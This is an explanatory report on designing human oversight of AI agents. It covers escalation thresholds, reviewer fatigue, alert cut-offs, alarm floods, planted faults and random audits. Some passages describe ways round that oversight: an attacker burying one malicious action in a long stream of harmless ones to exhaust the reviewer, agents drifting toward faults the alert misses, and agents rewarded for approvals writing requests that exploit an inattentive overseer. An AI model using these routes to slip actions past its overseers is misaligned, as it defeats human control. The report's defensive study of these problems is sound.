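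Turan first assumed a reviewer who never tires. He set the penalty at 50 for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for letting an action run without the approval it needed, and 1 for escalating a safe action. With these penalties, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could not reliably separate dangerous actions from safe ones. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, could safely let only a small share of actions through. A smaller penalty for forbidden actions would have made escalating everything less attractive.

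He then replaced the tireless reviewer with one whose reliability depends on how many cases she has reviewed that day. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

where C is her capacity, counted here in reviews. She catches everything for the first C reviews, then gets 2 percentage points worse with each one until she catches only a fifth. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that floor at her 65th review. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, whether the guard or the reviewer missed them.

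| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each review capacity, escalating every case lets through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the danger than escalating about two thirds of cases. Increasing capacity helps much more than improving the threshold. Going from 10 reviews to 50 at the best escalation rate cuts the share of danger let through from 56% to 22%.

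An attacker can exploit the same fatigue. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, Turan hid one malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that escalated 26% of them, the reviewer caught it every time until the stream reached about 100 actions. With a long enough stream, the attacker's success rate rose to about 80% under both guards.

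All of this was simulated, and Turan says the result follows from assuming a reviewer who gets steadily worse. The absolute figures also depend on one small, difficult list. Turan considers the figure for danger let through to be a lower bound, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

The labels are uncertain too. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. The word "risky" leaves room for disagreement, but human reviewers might disagree more or less than these simulated ones.

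The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the cases. Over-escalation does harm in the simulation because routine cases tire her before she reaches dangerous ones. If she could read the riskiest actions first, escalating more would only add less risky ones at the end of her day. Escalating everything would then let through the least danger, since even at her worst she catches a fifth of what she sees. An agent that has stopped for approval usually can't wait while she sorts a day's work, but whenever she finishes a case, she can still take the one most worth reviewing from the queue.

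To avoid approving the surplus unread, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time, and watching figures such as how long requests wait and how many each reviewer approves an hour. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In Turan's simulation, by contrast, every action that the guard doesn't escalate goes ahead.

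### Experts who tire or run out of time

Turan takes the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on learning to defer, in which a program learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to a person. Most of that research assumes that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their method, FALCON, accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled. The same hard case might go to the expert early in a session but to the program later, when the expert has become less reliable than the program.

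The simulated expert's accuracy rises to a peak as she warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor as she tires. In the largest test, in which the team sorts 200 pictures into 100 classes, she starts at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaks at 80% to 100% and can fall to between 40% and 50%. Only cases handed to her add to her fatigue, and she recovers fully before the next session. The designer sets roughly what share of cases she should handle, and the program learns by trial and error which ones to give her and when.

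Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across every possible division of work between expert and program, and FALCON had the highest average on all four of their image sets. When the methods could train on the fatigue pattern they would face in the test, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 percentage points if the expert hardly tired, by 3.8 with normal fatigue and by 5.0 with rapid fatigue. So accounting for fatigue is worthwhile mainly when the expert tires a lot.

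Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a decline measured in real people. In an earlier study, the share of cancers that radiologists found in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still did best with this decline, although the expert was simulated and the images were of colon tissue, not mammograms. The radiologists' decline is much gentler than the one in Turan's simulation, where the reviewer loses 80 percentage points in 40 reviews. If people who approve an agent's actions tire more like the radiologists, the case for escalating less is much weaker. Neither simulation allows for some cases being more tiring than others, which Zhang and colleagues list among their limitations.

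Alves and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed number of cases per analyst instead of a gradual decline. Their method, DeCCaF, uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimise the expected cost of errors within each analyst's limit. Without these limits, one outstanding analyst might receive every case. The limits can change from day to day without retraining, which helps when people work different shifts.

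Alves and colleagues report that the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the rival method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth it did no better than random assignment, because its estimates of which analysts would be right were no better than chance. Any rule that ranks cases by gain could fail in the same way if its estimated catch rates are poor.

Such a rule can also distort the records it learns from, because an analyst who receives the hardest cases will appear to get worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that their results remain comparable.

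### Agents that wait for the same person

When agents need answers rather than approval, they can often do something useful while they wait, so the value of attending to one agent depends on what the others can do. Wang and colleagues, who describe the two coding agents with questions about time zones and discounts, model this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information that it needs to finish its task. It can search existing records, which may not contain the answer, work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or ask a person whom all the agents share. That person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delay, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties in the model.

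Their example of why no agent-by-agent ranking can be optimal involves three agents with no other work to do. Agent A's task is urgent, but a single search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Agent B's task is a quarter as urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of finding the answer. Agent C's task is half as urgent as B's, and only the person can help. The table gives the expected total cost depending on which agent the person answers first.

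| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, because making B wait does little harm. Once C joins them, she should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for C. The order of A and B reverses even though neither has changed, so no score that depends only on an agent's own situation can be right in both cases. The formula for the gain from a look is such a score, so although it is a useful approximation for approvals, it can go wrong when an agent might solve its own problem while it waits.

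The exact solution takes the whole group into account, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wang and colleagues therefore solve only small problems exactly: each task with a person to itself, and each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the pairwise price of attention,

$$\Delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j$$

where V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i alone and V_ij that of the two tasks together. Suppose that the person is available half the time and that two agents can do nothing but wait for her, one with a delay cost of 4 per period and the other with 1. She should answer the more urgent one first, and the other then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. If either agent were likely to find its answer in the records, the price would be lower.

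Wang and colleagues' policy estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In every period it chooses the combination of searches, questions and answers with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The earlier models used one price, λ, for all processes, whereas here the price of an answer depends on which other tasks are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information, and that its cost is at most twice the optimum when no further search can succeed.

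In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of having every agent search once before asking. A fairer comparison is with a policy that makes the same calculation for each task but leaves out the pairwise prices. That policy's cost was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. In simulations, adding the prices reduced the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and by 12.1% with 48, mainly because agents searched more and asked less when others were waiting.

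However, Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer is 50% when the agent is idle and 75% when it has a single unit of other work. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also lead them to ask more, while lowering the total cost. Judging agents by how rarely they interrupt someone could therefore make them less efficient.

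Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out the tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline the agent did not know. It could search packets of documents that sometimes contained the deadline among outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person and always gave the right answer. The experiment had ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings.

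The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth, where the person was always available and searching was expensive. The pairwise prices helped most when searching was expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, saving an average of 11.2% compared with the version without prices. The saving varied widely between groups (standard deviation 27 percentage points), but the average was close to the model's prediction of 9.4%.

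The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times. They also recognised the delivery date whenever a packet contained it and never mistook another date for it. Wang and colleagues point out that these results reflect how they designed the documents and don't test in general whether agents can tell when they have found an answer. An agent that took an outdated delivery date for the current one would have had no reason to ask, so the person would never have heard about the mistake from it.

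The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. With wrong estimates, its average cost in the synthetic four-task cases was within 0.74% of the optimum, but individual cases were up to 10.3% above it. Underestimating the person's availability hurt performance most. When that estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy without pairwise prices did better.

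## Designing alerts for an overseer with limited attention

An escalation rule decides which cases reach the overseer, whereas an alert leaves every case available to her and automatically flags those more likely to be faults. She can still read the unflagged cases but has less reason to, and if the alert is accurate enough, she has no reason to read any case.

### How an alert divides the work

Two numbers describe a simple alert. Its sensitivity is the share of faults that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound actions that it leaves unflagged. The alert splits the work into a flagged pile and a silent pile with different fault rates. The odds of a fault (faults divided by sound actions) change as follows:

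$$\text{after a flag: } \times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}\qquad\qquad\text{after silence: } \times\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

If the overseer knows these numbers, she treats each pile as a separate process. With L = 10, c = 1 and λ = 5 again, she reads only piles with fault rates between 2.8% and 20.4%. The table applies this to 1,000 actions with a fault rate of 5%. Total loss is the harm from wrong decisions plus her hours of attention.

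| Sensitivity / specificity | Fault rate after a flag | Fault rate after silence | What she reads | Faults missed (of 50) | Sound actions blocked | Hours of attention | Total loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | – | – | everything | 24 | 101 | 120 | 462 |
| 50% / 80% | 11.6% | 3.2% | everything | 24 | 101 | 68 | 410 |
| 70% / 80% | 15.6% | 1.9% | flagged only | 17 | 130 | 34 | 331 |
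| 90% / 90% | 32.1% | 0.6% | nothing | 5 | 95 | 0 | 145 |

The best alert reduces the share of faults missed from 48% to 10%, but the overseer contributes nothing to this. She blocks what the alert flags and approves the rest, which a short program could do just as well, so she isn't a second check on the alert, even if her employer thinks she is.

With the middle alert, she reads the 225 flagged actions and approves the others unread. Blocking all 225 automatically would make the total loss 340 hours, so her reading saves only about 9 hours.

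The weakest alert doesn't change her errors at all. As long as she examines both piles, she approves and blocks at the same fault rates as before, and the alert only saves her some of the reading. An employer who measured missed faults would conclude that the alert was useless, although it saved 52 hours. (If her capacity is fixed, the saving lowers the price of her attention, and she will miss fewer faults here or somewhere else.)

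### Faults that the alert cannot detect

An alert with 90% sensitivity may flag nine in ten faults of every kind, or it may flag every fault except those of one kind. For example, the five faults that the best alert misses might all be leaks of customer data, which it never flags. Before the alert, the overseer examined everything and caught 52% of faults, so she caught two or three of the five if leaks are as easy to recognise as other faults. With the alert, she approves all five, so her miss rate for leaks rises from 48% to 100% while her overall miss rate falls to 10%.

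If the overseer knew that the remaining faults were all leaks, and that each one lost her more than about 17 hours, she would do best to also read the pile that the alert didn't flag. But she won't learn this from her own work, because she has stopped reading that pile. The problem may also grow over time, because agents that learn from which of their actions get through could shift towards faults that the alert misses.

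A single sensitivity figure for the whole alert is an average weighted by how common each kind of fault is, not by how much harm it does. A designer should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each kind of fault on the list of failures, and tell the overseer which kinds the alert doesn't cover.

### When accurate help brings more errors and more work

Boyacı and colleagues show that some of the bad effects of alerts would remain even if the machine were never wrong. In their model, the machine's report covers only part of the answer but is always correct, and the person takes it in without effort.

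Suppose a payment is fraudulent only if the supplier is new and the invoice is false. The machine checks whether the supplier is new. If the supplier isn't new, the payment is certainly sound. If the supplier is new, the payment is more likely to be fraudulent than it was before the check, and the overseer still has to judge the invoice. In the main version of the model, approving a fraudulent payment does as much harm as blocking a sound one.

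Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine's input always improves the person's overall accuracy and never increases missed faults, but it can increase false blocks and the person's effort. In an example using their formulas, 30% of payments are fraudulent, either kind of error loses 10 hours, and the machine clears half of all payments, so 60% of the rest are fraudulent.

| Per 1,000 payments | λ = 5, no machine | λ = 5, machine | λ = 10, no machine | λ = 10, machine |
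|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 91 | 22 | 251 | 38 |
| Sound payments blocked | 28 | 38 | 18 | 96 |
| Right decisions | 88% | 94% | 73% | 87% |
| Hours of attention | 1,228 | 769 | 287 | 454 |

False blocks increase because the overseer now believes at the outset that half the payments each have a 60% chance of being faulty, and she needs a lot of reassurance before she approves one of them. False blocks always increase if she examines payments both with and without the machine. They also increase if she used to approve everything unread and a flag now leads her to examine a payment or block it unread. If she used to examine payments and now blocks the flagged ones unread, false blocks increase only when the original fault rate was below a certain cutoff. They fall if she used to block everything.

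The machine lowers her effort when λ is 5 and raises it when λ is 10. When λ is 10 and she has no machine, she decides most payments on the general fault rate and reads very little. The machine moves half of the payments close to even odds, where she can no longer rely on that rate and reading is most useful. In this example, the machine increases her effort whenever λ is between about 8.6 and 24.7. Above that range, she reads nothing with or without it. Boyacı and colleagues point out that λ is high for people who are under time pressure or doing several things at once, which describes most overseers of many agents. An accurate alert installed to relieve an overloaded overseer may therefore make her busier.

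The machine increases the overseer's effort only if a flag makes her less certain whether there is a fault. If a flag in the example raised the fault rate from 30% to above 70%, she would be more certain than before, because the new rate would be further from even odds, and the machine would never increase her effort.

When the two errors do unequal harm, accuracy can be a misleading measure of an alert's value. In the first table of this section, the alert with 70% sensitivity raises the number of wrong decisions from 125 to 147 per thousand, but the harm they do falls from 342 hours to 297 because more of them are false blocks, which do less harm.

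In the electronic companion, Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to a machine that makes mistakes or that the person only partly trusts. Input from such a machine can also make her miss more faults, mainly when she strongly expected a fault and a reassuring signal leads her to start reading and approving. It never increases both kinds of error at once. If the fault rate stays between her two thresholds whatever the machine signals, her errors don't change and her effort falls, as in the 50% row above.

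These theorems assume that the overseer weighs every signal correctly. They also assume that reading the machine's report takes no attention, which is more reasonable for a red light than for a page of explanation.

### When showing less helps

A designer who knows more than the overseer has time to read must also decide how much to pass on. Extra information can make the overseer's decisions worse, even if she is free to ignore it and whoever provides it wants only good decisions. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows this in a model where the provider, called the principal, cares about the decision but not about the effort of reaching it. Full information is sure to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. If there are several, hiding part of one can lead the overseer to attend to another.

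Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out what to hide in a simple case. The reader chooses a number, her loss is the square of her error, and her effort is k times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading. She pays attention to the difference between two neighbouring messages only if

$$|a-a'|\ \ge\ \sqrt{k}\,\lVert v-v'\rVert$$

Here a and a′ are the numbers she would choose after each message, and v and v′ are the probabilities she would then assign to the possible states. The left side measures how much the difference matters to her decision, and the right side measures how hard it is to learn.

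Suppose that each day an agent's spending limit should go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, all equally likely, and that k = 0.6. If the designer displays the right answer, telling "up" from "down" is worth the overseer's effort because they are two steps apart. Telling "up" from "stay" is just as hard but isn't worth the effort, because they are only one step apart. So she only rules out either "up" or "down", moves the limit two thirds of a step in the opposite direction, and has an average loss of 0.22.

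Now suppose the designer also displays "stay" on about one in fifteen of the days that call for a change. This makes "stay" a little less definite and so easier to distinguish from the other messages, but her best response to it is still to leave the limit alone. She now does best to read every message in full. The extra effort benefits the designer by lowering her average loss to 0.045. But her effort rises from 0.13 to 0.35, so she is worse off when effort is counted (0.40 against 0.36) and would prefer the honest display.

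Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying and find it best when attention takes fairly little effort. When attention takes more effort, the principal should exaggerate, for instance by presenting neutral cases as leaning one way or the other. When it takes very little effort, the principal needs to do neither because the reader learns everything anyway.

Few oversight posts seem to meet the conditions for withholding information. Lipnowski and colleagues show that full information is always best when there are only two states, as when an overseer only has to tell faults from sound actions. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, add that full disclosure is also best when the reader has a fixed capacity for attention, since withholding works partly by making her pay more attention in total. An overseer working alone through a full shift has no spare attention.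 Withholding is therefore an option only for overseers who can increase their effort and must choose among several responses. Even then, a designer who displays "stay" when the answer is "up" is deceiving the overseer in individual cases, and the overseer may stop trusting the display if she notices.

Bloedel and Segal's model fits alerts better, because the reader's effort goes into understanding the message. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the effort goes into learning about the state, which fits someone reading through data. When the sender and the reader want the same thing and the state can take many values, the best messages are simple. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the sender gives a definite recommendation where the right action is clear-cut and the stakes are highest, and full details in intermediate cases. This draws the reader's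 attention to the intermediate cases and improves her decisions overall.

The result depends on the sender committing to a rule in advance. Without this commitment, even a well-meaning sender is tempted to exaggerate, and the reader learns to discount the sender's messages. The sender can then convey at most which action is better. A team has the same problem when it raises its own alerts to "critical" to make sure someone reads them. Publishing fixed criteria for each alert level is a form of commitment.

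If the sender wants something else, it does best by sending detailed messages that exploit the reader's inattention and lead her into mistakes. Bloedel and Segal have sellers in mind, but an agent whose training rewards approvals has a similar incentive when it writes its own requests. A long, detailed request is then no sign of honesty. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall’Ara, 2024) models a sender whose choice of information also affects how much effort the reader puts into looking, as well as what she does afterwards. For both reasons, the designer should decide what an approval request contains, and the agent should only fill it in.

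### The cut-off and the number of levels

Most alerts start from a risk score, and the designer chooses the score that triggers the alert. Suppose the scores of sound actions follow a bell curve, and the scores of faults follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. The table shows three cut-offs, measured in standard deviations above the average score of sound actions, followed by an alert with two levels. Everything else is the same as in the first table of this section.

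| Cut-off | Actions flagged | Fault rate after a flag | Fault rate after silence | What she reads | Faults missed | Sound actions blocked | Hours of attention | Total loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (2) | 37 | 42% | 3.6% | silent only | 25 | 58 | 51 | 362 |
| Medium (1) | 185 | 19% | 1.9% | flagged only | 16 | 133 | 12 | 304 |
| Lenient (0) | 522 | 8.9% | 0.7% | flagged only | 13 | 146 | 109 | 382 |
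| Amber (0.8) and red (1.8) | 186 amber, 53 red | 10% amber, 36% red | 1.6% | amber only | 15 | 96 | 40 | 287 |

With the strict cut-off, flags are so reliable that the overseer blocks flagged actions without reading them. She has to read all the other actions, because the lack of a flag is not a reliable sign that an action is safe. An overseer who assumed it was would skip the actions she needs to read. The lenient cut-off misses the fewest faults but takes about nine times as much attention as the medium one. The medium cut-off is within a few hours of the best possible single cut-off.

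Designers often choose a lenient cut-off, which flags more cases, because a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. This reasoning ignores the time the overseer spends checking the extra alerts. It is sounder when she has time to spare, or when the loss L from a missed fault is so large that she needs to read even the cases that raised no alert.

Two alert levels work better than one here, mainly because the overseer blocks fewer sound actions. She can block red cases at once and read the amber ones. This is close to the approach of Bloedel and Segal, who recommend definite advice in extreme cases and details in intermediate ones. A third or fourth level makes sense only if she would respond to it differently, such as by calling a colleague. Otherwise she has to remember what each level means and gains little from it.

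Overseers know how hard their work is, but letting them set their own alerts is risky because people may undervalue such help when it matters most. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered people ways to make a task less demanding and varied how much they could earn by doing it accurately. When accuracy earned more, people paid more for the help, but the increase was smaller than if they had judged their own attention correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. An overseer moved to a riskier set of agents might likewise change her settings too little, so someone should recalculate them when the stakes change.

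### Grouping alerts and attaching evidence

When agents share a model or a set of instructions, one mistake can set off dozens of alerts. Process plants have long had this problem. *Lead process safety metrics*, a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm flood as a rate that the operator can't effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

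Plants reduce alarm floods by grouping related alarms, highlighting the first one in a group, and suppressing a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same quantity has sounded, according to Instrumentation Tools' forum post *Alarm System Management*. For agents, it is natural to group alerts by common cause, such as all those that began after a change to a shared instruction file. The overseer can then read one case carefully and correct the instruction. But a group may include a case that only looks like the others, and she may dismiss it along with them. A designer can reduce this risk by grouping only alerts with the same trigger and separately showing any case that also triggers another alert.

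A few badly set alerts often cause much of the load. In a student thesis on one industrial site that had never managed its alarms, Snelgar identified the worst ones over six months and found improvements that could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

Evidence attached to an alert is useful if it could still change the overseer's decision. A flag from the 70% alert has already raised her estimate of the chance of a fault from 5% to 15.6%. Repeating the score or listing the features that produced it may make the flag sound more convincing, but it gives her no reason to raise that estimate further. Seeing what the program didn't check helps her more. If the program flagged a payment because the supplier is new, she needs the invoice and the order side by side. Such evidence lowers λ for the flagged pile, which widens the range of fault rates at which she reads and makes her reading more accurate.

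If the program has settled part of the question for certain, the alert should state that part plainly so that the overseer doesn't check it again. Bloedel notes that a sender may also gain from making the language simpler or more complex without changing the information, depending on how attention costs work.

### Limits on the alert rate

Industrial standards limit how many alarms control room operators should receive. The best known, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide EEMUA 191, recommends an average of at most 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and a peak of at most 10 in ten minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2 builds on it. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares these limits with much higher figures from industry, including daily averages of 1,200 alarms in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Peaks in the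 power industry reached 350 alarms in ten minutes, which leaves under two seconds for each.

High alarm rates can be dangerous in themselves. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how people add an alarm each time they think of something else that could go wrong, until so many go off in bad conditions that they overload the operator and cause failures. Each addition seems sensible because the person making it considers only the new alarm, not the attention it takes from all the others.

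These numbers are approximate. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system supplier Emerson, puts the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour, twice EEMUA's recommended average. It adds that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The Energy Institute's companion guide to EEMUA 191 explains why factors other than the number of alarms matter.

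For agents, it is better to limit the time an overseer spends on alerts than to adopt a fixed limit of twelve alerts an hour. Twelve an hour leave five minutes for each, which is plenty for reviewing a payment but not a change to unfamiliar code. If a flagged code change takes 15 minutes to review and the overseer should spend no more than half her time on alerts, she can handle two an hour.

A limit on alerts also limits how many actions the agents can take. With the medium cut-off, 185 actions in every 1,000 produce an alert, so a limit of one alert every ten minutes allows the agents about 32 actions an hour in total. The strict cut-off would allow more, since it flags only 37 actions in every 1,000, but it would raise the fault rate among unflagged actions from 1.9% to 3.6%. At that rate the overseer should read the unflagged actions too, so she would have more to read despite receiving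 fewer alerts. If the cut-off is already about right, the better response to too many alerts is to slow the agents down, add overseers or improve the score.

A safety calculation that counts the overseer's response to an alert as a safeguard should include the chance that she responds wrongly. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* says that some plants assume an unrealistic failure rate for the operator in these calculations, especially where there are more alarms than an operator can manage.

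### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

An overseer can trust an alert system too much by acting on a flag without checking it, or by taking silence as proof that an action is sound. Researchers who study warnings use "compliance" for following an alarm and "reliance" for depending on its silence. An overseer can have too much of one and too little of the other, so asking whether she trusts the system doesn't reveal much.

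In this framework, the overseer's best plan with the 90% alert above is to block every flagged action and approve every silent one. Either behavior is over-trust only if she is wrong about the fault rate among those actions. To check, a designer has to compare the overseer's estimate of each rate with the rate an audit finds.

Suppose an overseer has the 70% alert but thinks it is as good as the 90% one. She believes a third of flagged actions are faulty, when the true figure is 15.6%, so she blocks all 225 unread. This stops 190 sound actions instead of 130. Retries and complaints will probably reveal her mistake. Her decisions also show it directly, because she blocks flagged actions at the same rate whether they are faulty or obviously sound, and she seldom opens the attached evidence. More accurate flags would help, and so would telling her how often a flag is wrong.

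It is also sometimes reasonable for the overseer to ignore flags. If a process has a fault rate of 1% and its alert has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, only 2.3% of flagged actions are faulty. That is below her attention threshold, so she does best to approve flagged actions unread as well. Reminding her to take alerts seriously won't change that, so the designer should improve the alert or remove it.

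Too much trust in silence is much harder to notice. Suppose a new version of the agent makes different mistakes, and the alert's sensitivity drops from 70% to 30% while its specificity stays the same. The fault rate in the silent pile rises from 1.9% to 4.4%. If the overseer knew this, she would start reading that pile and miss about 20 of its 35 faults. Because she doesn't know, she misses all 35. Nobody complains about an approved action until the harm appears, and she gets fewer alerts than before, which looks like an improvement. If the alert program crashed, her screen would look the same as on a day without faults. A display of how many actions the program has checked in the past hour would reveal the crash, but only checking silent actions can reveal the loss of sensitivity.

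## Getting overseers to look where no alert sounds

An overseer who approves unflagged cases without reading them may be making good use of her time, so asking her to be more careful is unlikely to change much. Her employer may still want her to read those cases, because the alert misses some kinds of fault or because she bears only part of the harm from a missed fault. The employer can plant faults among the cases, audit some of her decisions, or change what she gains and loses by checking.

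### Planted faults

Many airports plant faults with a system called threat image projection. It inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags, usually in 1% to 4% of them. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the screen shows at once whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, the staff inspect the bag further. The system gives each screener a score. It also makes threat images less rare, which helps because people are worse at spotting rare targets.

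In the approve-or-block model, another reason to plant faults is that they can make the work worth examining. With L = 10, c = 1 and λ = 5, an overseer's attention threshold is a fault rate of 2.8%, so at a rate of 1% she approves everything unread. If her employer adds 31 planted faults to every 1,000 actions, the rate rises to 4%. She then does best to examine the work, and the share of faults she catches rises from none to about 36%. Adding only 18 planted faults would make no difference, because the rate would still be below the threshold.

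With planting, for every 1,000 real actions, she catches between three and four of the ten real faults, but she also wrongly blocks about 58 sound actions and uses about 77 hours of attention. If a missed fault does only 10 hours of damage, the employer would have done better without planting. Planting is worthwhile only if a missed fault really does more than about 38 hours of damage while she treats it as doing 10.

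Planting faults also works only if missing a planted fault matters as much to the overseer as missing a real one. A planted fault does no harm, so the employer has to create a consequence for missing it. If that consequence is half as bad for her as missing a real fault, she goes back to approving everything unread. The European Union prescribes extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

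The overseer must also be unable to tell planted faults from real ones. If one in six planted faults looks artificial, she blocks those on sight. The faults she can find only by reading are then rarer, so she reads less closely, and the share of real faults she catches falls from 36% to 25%, while her score on planted faults is still about 37%. If one in three looks artificial, she catches only 10% of real faults but scores 40% on planted ones.

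Visual artifacts in planted images seem to be a small problem at airports. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine real planted images in a simulated task. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made screeners more likely to find it. Without these images, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Planted items that seemed to pass through other objects made no clear difference. Screeners have to look at every bag, so an odd angle only makes an item easier to notice, whereas an overseer can use such clues to decide what to skip.

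For AI agents, Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest planting mistakes by either altering a correct output or reusing a real mistake that the AI once made and someone corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may not resemble real mistakes, which are in limited supply. The employer has to make sure that a planted action can't run even if the overseer approves it.

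Planted faults also measure skill fairly well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. An earlier study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another. The new result supports using planted images to measure skill, but all these screeners saw planted images, so the study can't show whether planting made them better at finding real threats.

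Scoring an overseer reliably takes many planted faults. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, provided that screeners missed at least a tenth of the images. Buser and colleagues cite advice to require a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted faults, and reaching 0.9 about 390. At 31 planted faults per 1,000 actions, an overseer would have to handle about 12,000 actions before her employer had a score with a reliability of 0.9.

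The usual airport system also records only whether screeners find the planted items, not how often they stop harmless bags. An overseer judged this way could get a perfect score by blocking everything, so her employer needs to count false blocks too, for instance by including some actions known to be sound.

Reliable AI may give people too little practice as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as gaining skill when they work through the AI's failures and losing it when they don't. In this model, the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must handle themselves to keep their skill. In the paper's radiology example, that share is above nine in ten. Planted faults could supply some of that practice, but only for the kinds of failure someone has thought to plant.

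### Random audits

Whether audits of her decisions motivate an overseer depends partly on whether she can predict them.

Suppose an auditor can check 5% of the actions an overseer approves, and the overseer faces a penalty equivalent to 200 hours for each missed fault the auditor finds. If the auditor chooses at random, the average penalty per missed fault is 10 hours, as in the running example. If the overseer knows which 5% the auditor will check, she should read those and approve the rest unread. Because audits are rare, the penalty has to be severe, and limited liability may rule out one that large. If the most she can lose is 40 hours' pay, the auditor would have to check a quarter of her approvals to keep the average penalty at 10 hours.

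Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator who repeatedly inspects a firm. The firm's quality changes partly by chance and partly through its own effort, and it earns more when people think its quality is high. If inspections come on fixed dates, the firm works hard just before each one and slacks off afterwards. The cheapest way to keep up its effort is to make an inspection equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was.

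If the regulator mainly wants information, however, scheduled reviews are better than random inspections, which may come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues contrast aircraft, which get a certain check every 400 to 600 flight hours, with restaurant kitchens, which inspectors visit at random. When both incentives and information matter, the best policy leaves a recently inspected firm alone for a fixed period. The regulator then inspects some of the firms whose period has ended and puts the others in a pool for random inspection.

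An employer could treat overseers in the same way, but a guaranteed break from review is safe only if quality changes slowly, and an overseer can suddenly stop reading. Scheduled reviews are easier to organise, and they become more attractive if the overseer cares about the work or has other strong incentives.

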